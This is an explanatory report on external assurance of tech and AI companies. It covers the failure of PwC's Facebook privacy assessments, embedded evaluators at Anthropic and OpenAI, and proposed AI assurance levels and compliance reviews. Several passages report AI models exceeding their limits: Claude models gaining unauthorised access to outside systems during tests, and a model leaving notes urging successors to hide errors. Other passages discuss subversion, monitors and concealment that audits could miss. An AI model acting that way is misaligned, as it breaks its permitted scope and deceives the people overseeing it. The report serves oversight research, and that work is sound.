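PwC (2017) covered the period from 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 and gave the opinion that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. Here, "reasonable assurance" describes the protection users received. PwC called its work an "examination" and its conclusion an "opinion", the terms for a full audit rather than a limited review.

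PwC (2017) gathered evidence through inquiry (asking people), observation and inspection of records. Gray (2018), who had previously worked at the FTC, found in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that the assessments cite the attestation standards of the AICPA and the IAASB. Gray thinks they were probably a form of SOC 2 report, but cautions that the redactions make it impossible to be sure which standards applied.

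Facebook wrote the criteria for its privacy assessments. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2015), from the previous assessment, refers to "Company-specific criteria", and Facebook (2015) told the FTC that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined its privacy programme. In its 2017 opinion, PwC likewise took the programme as Facebook's management had described it. PwC did not evaluate whether Facebook complied with privacy laws or had interpreted them correctly.

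### The dates side by side

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued Facebook in 2019 for misleading investors about the affair. The SEC (2019) alleges that the researcher's company paid about 270,000 people to install an app and take a personality survey. The app also collected data on many of their friends, which brought the total to tens of millions of people.

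| Date | Event | Assessment period |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | The researcher agrees to collect data for Cambridge Analytica | 2013–2015 |
| Summer 2014 to May 2015 | The researcher transfers data on about 30 million American users | Began in 2013–2015, ended in 2015–2017 |
| December 2015 | The Guardian reports the story; within days the researcher and Cambridge Analytica confirm to Facebook that he passed on personality scores | 2015–2017 |
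| June 2016 | The researcher tells Facebook that he also handed over names, birthdays and other underlying data | 2015–2017 |
| April 2017 | PwC signs its report on the 12th; Cambridge Analytica certifies that it received the underlying data and has deleted it | After the period |
| March 2018 | Facebook publicly acknowledges that it learned of the violation in 2015 | After the period |

Two of PwC's assessments are open to question, because most of the data was collected in the period covered by the first, and Facebook learned of its sale to Cambridge Analytica in the period covered by the second. According to the SEC, more than 30 Facebook employees eventually knew of the sale, including senior managers in the legal and privacy groups.

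### What lay outside the tests

The Justice Department alleged that Facebook's enforcement of its rules for app developers depended partly on how much money a developer brought Facebook. In 2013, Facebook considered cutting off data access for apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while only asking bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data. The department also alleged that Facebook never told the assessor about this uneven enforcement. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

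Facebook announced in 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, but after the April 2015 deadline it privately let more than two dozen developers keep their access, some of them until June 2018. A random sample of developers would almost certainly have missed them. If 25 out of a million developers had kept this access, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them only about 0.15% of the time. Asking Facebook's engineers for a list of every developer still using the old system would have been much more effective.

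PwC also left out companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own controls. The FTC noticed this gap and complained, in emails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018), that the 2015 report did not show how Facebook had dealt with the effect of acquisitions on its privacy programme. FTC staff asked about acquisitions again in 2017. These questions were sensible but had little to do with the app developers.

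The FTC released the 2017 report with heavy redactions, and EPIC sued for the full text, according to the Benton Institute's *Privacy group sues FTC for records on Facebook's privacy program*. Without the full tests and results, outsiders can't tell whether PwC looked at the Cambridge Analytica incident and considered it immaterial, or Facebook never told PwC about it.

### Why a favourable report was possible

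Narrow criteria are the best explanation for both periods. Until April 2015, Facebook's own rules allowed the researcher's app to collect friends' data, so a test of whether apps stayed within their permissions could have found no violations. The researcher broke the rules by passing the data on. Facebook did not generally vet developers, who only had to tick a box agreeing to its policies. If the control was "developers must accept our policies", PwC could have found that it worked.

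The AICPA had published stricter criteria, a detailed set of privacy principles with examples of controls, but Gray found that Facebook and Google used customised checklists that bore no resemblance to them. Gray also saw no sign in the redacted reports that the companies had mapped where users' data went. Even a map that ended at the developers would at least have raised the question of what happened to the data next.

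A second explanation is that PwC relied too heavily on what Facebook's managers told it. Gray argues that such assessments can be circular: management asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable, and the assessor certifies the programme on the strength of that assertion. This is somewhat unfair to attestation in general, because the practitioner can test management's assertion against other evidence. Gray accepts that a sufficiently detailed attestation can look very much like an audit. But the criticism would apply wherever PwC tested a control only by asking the person responsible whether it worked. The public record doesn't establish how often that happened.

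Relying on management can fail in two ways. Managers may not know about a problem, so asking them won't reveal it. Gray thinks this is the usual situation in FTC privacy cases. Managers may also know about a problem and not mention it, which is closer to what the Justice Department alleged about the enforcement of developer rules. An assessor can reduce this second risk by asking for specific records. Managers can simply answer yes to "Do you enforce your developer rules?", but "Give us every known case of a developer selling user data since February 2015, and show us what you did about it" should have produced the Cambridge Analytica file. If Facebook had left that file out, it would have been hard to call the omission a misunderstanding.

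An assessment of controls may have had no way to catch the sale itself, since the researcher and Cambridge Analytica made their deal outside Facebook and the company's records need not have shown it. An assessment was much more likely to be able to catch the failure from December 2015. By then Facebook's staff had confirmed the violation and the Guardian had reported it, 16 months before PwC signed its report. A search for news about the client would have been enough to raise the question.

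Facebook's response should also have been tested. On the day the article appeared, its staff told the researcher and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, which looks like a working control. However, the researcher's account in June 2016 contradicted what both had said the previous December. An assessor who followed the case that far should have asked whether anyone had verified the deletions.

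### The defence of the assessments

PwC could reasonably argue that it did what the order asked. The order called for an assessment of Facebook's own programme under accepted professional standards, and even Gray concedes that the AICPA only recommended its privacy principles. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, later said of such orders that "we probably would write them differently", according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The FTC also received the reports and could have demanded more information.

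The assessment work may have been more than superficial. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that the first assessment's conclusion rested on an "exhaustive" examination, though the company had an interest in making the work sound thorough. The process may also have led to some improvements. Facebook introduced a control for assessing acquisitions in 2015, the year FTC staff first pressed it on the subject.

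An opinion that controls worked "in all material respects" also allows for individual failures. That is a weak defence of the opinion here, because an incident involving about 30 million people could easily change a reader's view of whether the controls worked.

*FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (Communications Daily, 2019) quotes a letter in which the FTC's chairman wrote that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors, "in this case and others", by declining to re-approve those who had been "insufficiently rigorous". The letter doesn't name PwC, but earlier documents identify the firm as Facebook's assessor.

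PwC had also given Google's privacy programme a clean report in 2012. The FTC sued Google that year for getting around privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, and MLex notes that the agency acted on a newspaper story rather than the assessment.

### What changed in 2019

Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion and accept a new order from the FTC. That order, *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), took effect in April 2020 and addresses most of the weaknesses in the earlier assessments.

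| Subject | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Management's statements | No specific limit on relying on them | No finding may rely primarily on them, and the assessor must sign a statement to that effect |
| Facts known to the company | No express duty to tell the assessor everything material | Facebook must disclose all material facts and must not misrepresent them |
| Evidence | The assessor explains how the controls meet the order | The assessor also identifies the documents, samples and interviews used, and explains why they are sufficient |
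| Result | The assessor certifies that the controls work | The assessor judges each part of the programme and identifies gaps and weaknesses |
| Incidents | No separate report to the assessor | Facebook reports developers' misuse of 500 or more users' data to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming it |

The reporting rule would probably have made the biggest difference. Facebook confirmed the transfer to Cambridge Analytica within days of the Guardian article, so under the new order it would have had to send the assessor a report by about mid-January 2016. It would also have had to update the report every 30 days until it had finished its investigation and remedies.

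The new order also bars Facebook from letting a developer's advertising budget affect how it punishes that developer's violations. The assessor meets a committee of independent directors every quarter, without management present for part of the meeting. The FTC can obtain the assessor's documents within ten days of asking, and the assessor can't refuse on grounds of confidentiality or legal privilege.

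The first report under these rules was more candid. Protiviti, the new assessor, stated that it had not relied primarily on management, and it described the gaps and weaknesses it found. According to MLex, it concluded that the foundations of an effective programme were in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary". In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, said the agreement had improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy. But MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a 230-page report in which the full explanation of the weaknesses was blacked out, so the public still couldn't see the details.

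### What this means for a lighter review

A practitioner doing a limited-assurance review relies more on questions to staff, and so would struggle to meet the 2019 order's ban on relying primarily on management. A practitioner reviewing an AI developer could still adopt the less demanding parts of the order. The engagement letter could require the developer to disclose all material facts and to send the practitioner every serious incident report when it is written. The practitioner could also search the news and ask staff outside the compliance team what worries them. At Facebook, employees in political advertising had asked for an investigation of Cambridge Analytica in September 2015, before the Guardian published its story.

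Some failures would still require a technical test to detect. When the FTC later proposed modifying the order again, it alleged that Facebook had told users that apps they no longer used would stop receiving their nonpublic information, but that some continued to receive it from April 2018. A practitioner could find this by checking what data such an app still received, but not by reading the policy.

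### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Facebook had to police millions of developers, whereas a frontier AI company makes few major release decisions, so rare exceptions are easier to find. The closest parallel to Cambridge Analytica is a customer who misuses a model after getting access to it, but much of a governance framework concerns decisions inside the company.

Unlike a developer that volunteers for a review, Facebook was under a government order that carried financial penalties, yet its assessor allegedly didn't receive all the relevant information. Such a developer may be more cooperative than Facebook was, or it may agree only to a narrower review.

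The case is also famous because the assessment failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often favourable reports are wrong. It came to light because journalists found a buyer and a large set of stolen profiles. If an AI developer skips a risk assessment and the model happens to cause no harm, there may be no such evidence, and a mistaken favourable report could go uncorrected indefinitely.

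## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

PwC tested a list of controls that Facebook had written, and may never have heard about the incident that mattered most. One remedy is to let outside assessors see what employees see. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams in October 2026. METR is the research organisation that compared AI companies' frameworks. Outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's are called embedded evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with a narrower programme, and within three weeks a researcher at one of the participating organisations had publicly complained about the access.

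Embedded evaluators can collect much better evidence than a practitioner doing a limited-assurance review. But so far they have mostly used it to judge how dangerous the models are, not whether the company followed its governance framework. No professional standard specifies how much they must check before they publish a view.

### What Anthropic's policy promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for two kinds of outside review. One is the roughly annual check on procedural compliance mentioned earlier, which has much the same purpose as a limited-assurance review. In the other, outsiders examine whether the evidence and reasoning in Anthropic's Risk Reports are sound. The commitment to this second kind is soft, because in version 3.0 of the policy Anthropic undertook only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic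 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's oversight trust may also request a review of the August 2026 report, but had not done so when thezvi wrote about it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A practitioner could hardly find Anthropic in breach of a promise to work towards something, but the company has done a fair amount. METR's website lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published between October 2025 and November 2026.

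### Three tiers of access

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, which adds the employee-like access.

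Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, Infobae reports. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share such details after an internal sign-off when the stakes justify it. The METR team also may not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

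The exclusion for privileged material probably deserves the most attention. A company that expects a lawsuit over an incident may run its investigation through its lawyers, and outside evaluators then can't see the frankest account of what went wrong.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms look better than what the companies first wanted. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

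Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and can refuse access. In September it declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

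### Who pays

Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, which covers trying to make models misbehave, assessing whether they act as intended, and testing safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but admitted the details were still being worked out. By October, Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access.

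Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR funds its own work and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, point to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff.

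On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should not be owned by frontier AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or receive payment that depends on the findings. An AI company can fund its evaluator directly without breaking these rules, and companies ordinarily pay for their own audits. The rule on other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If it earns substantial fees from installing Claude for its clients, then unlike METR, it has a reason not to upset Anthropic.

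### The survey behind a risk report

METR's most detailed published review predates the embedded team. It covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Anthropic reasoned that the model could not do the job of an entry-level AI researcher at the company, and treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences. Most of the company's automated tests were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

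METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes this survey. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so sixteen such answers can't establish that a risk is very low.

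Five of the 16 had initially given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that people might give safer answers in a conversation with their employer than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic shared. It also learned that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

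One of METR's wider objections to the argument was that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while humans choose the direction. Another was that Anthropic had not explained why dangerous automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in other fields, such as biology.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence.

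An assurance practitioner's conclusion would depend on the wording of the claim. The practitioner could accept that "the risk from this model is very low", because they may use evidence from anywhere, but not that "the evidence in this report shows that the risk is very low", since METR considered that evidence inadequate. Reporting only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" omits this distinction.

A limited review of the survey could have caught the miscounted answer by comparing the published sentence with the 16 responses. In assurance, the company usually then corrects the error and the practitioner issues a clean report, so the public never learns about it. METR instead published two versions of its review, one of the report as received and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the error. METR (2026) recommends the version that reviews the uncorrected report.

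METR spent about seven weeks on the review, from 6 March to 27 April, and drew on answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. METR (2026) says it worked from an unredacted copy in that earlier review, which was of a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developers' work. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the survey criticisms. To its credit, it neither did so nor redacted anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

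### Two reviews of the August report

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report within about two weeks of each other, and they rest on very different evidence.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by the company is very unlikely. METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again held a veto and made no redactions.

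METR agreed to this review on the old terms, before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. Although the review appeared on 20 October, five days after that announcement, the embedded team did not write it with that access. Reviewers who only read a report can find gaps in its logic, but they can't check whether it matches the company's logs. Even a modest limited-assurance review, with a few interviews and a few original records, would give better evidence on that point.

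The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dates from 5 November and was part of what METR calls a high-access assessment. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive data on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

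A compliance review would struggle to reach a judgment like this one, and the hypothetical review of OpenAI's framework had to leave out the same kind. METR had the data and expertise to form its own opinion, but "plausible" is still only an opinion and falls well short of a finding that Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, so a practitioner would first have to establish which wording applied in July.

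### An incident found while preparing for METR

Anthropic found one incident while preparing transcripts for METR, before METR's evaluators had looked for it. On 30 July the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had used AI agents to quickly search about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. In August, staff assembling the transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

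Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases of similar or worse severity.

As with OpenAI's incident log, sampling the original 141,000 transcripts could not have turned up the missing incident. A practitioner doing a limited review might have found it by requesting all the transcripts of tests with internet access and comparing them with the set Anthropic had searched. Much of the benefit came from requesting records, which takes little effort and doesn't require an evaluator to work on site.

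### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI had let outsiders in before, on tight terms. In 2025 METR made 17 recommendations about how the company had tested whether someone could retrain its open model, gpt-oss, to be dangerous. METR (2025) describes the scope as "intentionally narrow", and OpenAI had to approve the published account. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

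In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under a White House accord. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Reinforcement learning is the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

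| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed; the terms of a further assessment of monitoring are not settled |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
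| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only staff use; a longer assessment may follow in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Goodfire's part looks more like consulting than assurance, because the client is the main beneficiary. The public could learn something new from the other three. However, as thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A limited-assurance review of the Frontier Governance Framework would therefore examine something this programme does not, even though the programme gives its evaluators access to source code, training data and unreleased models that few accountants would see.

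Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair answer for a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the program falls short of Altman's promise, which had no such qualification.

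Employees may also be reluctant to talk. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge.

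### Apollo's terms

Apollo agreed to assess four claims about "subversion", which here means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims are unsettled. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising its successors to hide errors from users.

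OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. It may also redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

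Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a team had ignored a month of alerts, Apollo would have to find the alerts in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. An assurance practitioner would also want to corroborate the engineer's account, but could let an unresolved suspicion affect the conclusion without asking the company's permission to describe it.

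### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to. Meinke said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that outside experts told TechCrunch this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act on their creators' goals.

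Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators have access to the largest training run OpenAI has done, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed by what looked to him like an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Chen described a reinforcement learning run, which is one part of one model's training. They dispute whether this is a starting point or the limit. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate.

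OpenAI's November announcement gives Meinke some support, because in it OpenAI promised Apollo more than one model for the first stage ("selected public and unreleased models"). But Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detectability. If the first stage covers only training, OpenAI could reasonably hold back records of internal use until later.

### Treating it as a scope limitation

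An accountant would treat Apollo's inability to get evidence it needs as a scope limitation. The effect on the conclusion is the same whether the company withholds the evidence out of sincere worry about trade secrets or to hide something. The size of the evidence gap depends on the claim being assessed. Apollo could reach a clean conclusion about a single training run if it and OpenAI agreed to assess only that run. If the claims stay as broad as Apollo announced them, its conclusion has to reflect the missing evidence.

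The table applies this to each claim, on the assumption that Apollo never gets beyond the single run.

| Claim | What the run could support | Likely result if the claim stays broad |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A conclusion about one stage of one model's training | Qualified at best, since other stages or models could have encouraged it |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A conclusion about versions of that model, if Apollo can run its own tests on them | Qualified, or no conclusion if OpenAI restricts the tests |
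| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Almost nothing, because the evidence is in records of staff using the models | No conclusion |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Whether monitors catch it during that run | Qualified, because models may reason differently in use |

OpenAI picked the run, so Apollo can't treat it as a random sample and extend the result to OpenAI's other models. The choice is still sensible, since the largest run is probably among the most important to examine.

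Apollo could realistically report that it could not reach a conclusion on the claim about internal use, which is the claim closest to what happened at Hugging Face. Nightingale's researchers expect this outcome without distinguishing among the four claims, and their prediction is premature while negotiations continue.

If the restrictions stay, Apollo can narrow its claims, disclaim a conclusion or withdraw, just like a practitioner who runs into such restrictions partway through a job. Narrowing the claims would be honest only if the report's title and opening lines identified the single run. Withdrawing would at least not hide the disagreement, which Meinke has already made public.

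Apollo Research examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and "declined to provide any formal assessment", according to its *Scheming research* page. No date has been set for Apollo's final report on OpenAI.

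## Proposed assurance levels and compliance reviews for frontier AI companies

The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI would be easier to judge if assessors had a shared scale for how deeply they had examined a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed one in January, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A 2025 proposal, closer to a limited-assurance review, would have an outsider check whether a company follows its own governance framework.

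Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which developed the AIUC-1 certificate and would probably benefit if audits became common.

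### The four AI Assurance Levels

The levels differ in how much the auditors can see, how long they spend, and how far they have to trust the company.

| Level | Time and access | Main evidence | Example of a conclusion | Deception it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; use of one system from outside, with its safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditors' own tests; the company's written statements; interviews with key staff about who reports to whom | In three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment |
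| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents | A repeat of some of the company's tests; release records; interviews across several departments | The auditors reproduced the company's test results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this model | Hidden systems, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud |
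| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Automated monitoring; accounts of computing power; review of major decisions as they happen | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion and compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; full access for several independently chosen teams; surprise inspections | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new evasion techniques and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

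Suppose a developer secretly trains a second model without safeguards. Auditors at AAL-1 would have no way of knowing. At AAL-2 they would see records of how the company used its computing power and might notice something odd, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors should find a large training run if the records of computing power are good enough, and AAL-4 auditors should find even a fairly small one. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" because it could support an agreement on AI safety between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China.

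The proposal's cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest, for example, that a company could count as leading if it built a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly qualify.

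### Where a limited-assurance review fits

AAL-1 and the accountants' lower grade are both called "limited assurance", but they belong to different scales. Accountants grade how much evidence supports a conclusion about a particular claim, however narrow. The AALs also reflect how much of the company the auditors could see and what kind of deception they could miss.

An accountant who compared every saved version of OpenAI's framework could give reasonable assurance, the accountants' higher grade, that the company published its changes on time. But this work would reveal almost nothing about hidden models and would fall far short of AAL-3. Conversely, auditors with AAL-2 access might check too few incident records to give more than limited assurance on how well the company triaged incidents.

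A limited-assurance review of a governance framework corresponds roughly to AAL-1, because it is short, depends heavily on what the company says, and would probably miss deliberate concealment. But a practitioner who compares release sign-offs with launch dates is looking for gaps between policy and practice, which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to find only from AAL-2 upwards. The practitioner may also never use the model, while testing it is most of the work at AAL-1. Labelling the report "AAL-1" would therefore lead readers to think that someone had tested the model. It would be better to give the accountants' grade, limited assurance, and describe the practitioner's access separately.

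The scales also differ in how long their findings hold. An accountant's conclusion covers a fixed period and remains true of that period, whereas Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when something important changes, such as the model or its safeguards.

### Compliance reviews of governance frameworks

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent party assess whether a company follows its framework. They leave the framework's adequacy to a separate kind of review. They avoid the word "audit", partly because audits usually give more assurance.

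The researchers compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), AI evaluation organisations such as METR, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. The Big Four score high on everything except AI expertise, where they score low. Evaluation organisations have that expertise but had never carried out a compliance review. The researchers therefore favour an accounting firm that subcontracts AI specialists. This is sensible, although PwC's favourable report on Facebook shows that experience with compliance work doesn't guarantee a good result.

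The reviewer could use the same four kinds of information as an internal auditor. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, is easy to provide and carries little security risk, but a reviewer who sees nothing else may not notice if staff ignore the rules. Procedural information, such as approval emails and internal reports, gives more detail. To learn what happens in practice, the reviewer could gather operational information by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and watching a process from start to finish. Technical information, such as system logs and evaluation results, provides the strongest evidence.

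The simplest way to grade compliance is to mark each commitment as written, either pass or fail or on a scale. This is cheap, and outsiders can easily follow it, but the grades for vague commitments will be debatable. Alternatively, the company could break each commitment into controls that a reviewer can test. In a hypothetical example, the company wants its safety case to stay accurate after a model's release. Its controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer would test a random selection of controls.

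Controls would solve much of the problem with vague rules found in the review of OpenAI's framework. But a company could hold every meeting its controls require and still have an inaccurate safety case. Facebook's list of 61 privacy controls had a similar weakness. Before testing controls, a reviewer should therefore ask whether carrying them out would fulfill the company's commitment.

Homewood and colleagues also consider grading the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. To reach level three, a common target, a company that promised to forecast when its models would reach dangerous thresholds might have to make those forecasts consistently and use them in its decisions. They think such grading probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

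A company could publish nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with planned fixes. It could also share more with governments and large customers than with the public. The researchers combine these choices into three versions of the review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and several specialists |
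| Information | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Grading | Framework as written | A few controls | Detailed controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to breaches | No delay to development or release | Some delays until the company complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
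| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give the public very little assurance, because they might not learn the result and the company could wait to commission a review until it expected a good result. The more ambitious version is the closest to a limited-assurance review, but the public would see only the overall result, not the summary of work that ISAE 3000 requires in the practitioner's report. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either version for a first review.

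They also concede that reviews have real costs:

- Outsiders could leak or misuse secrets. One study they cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.
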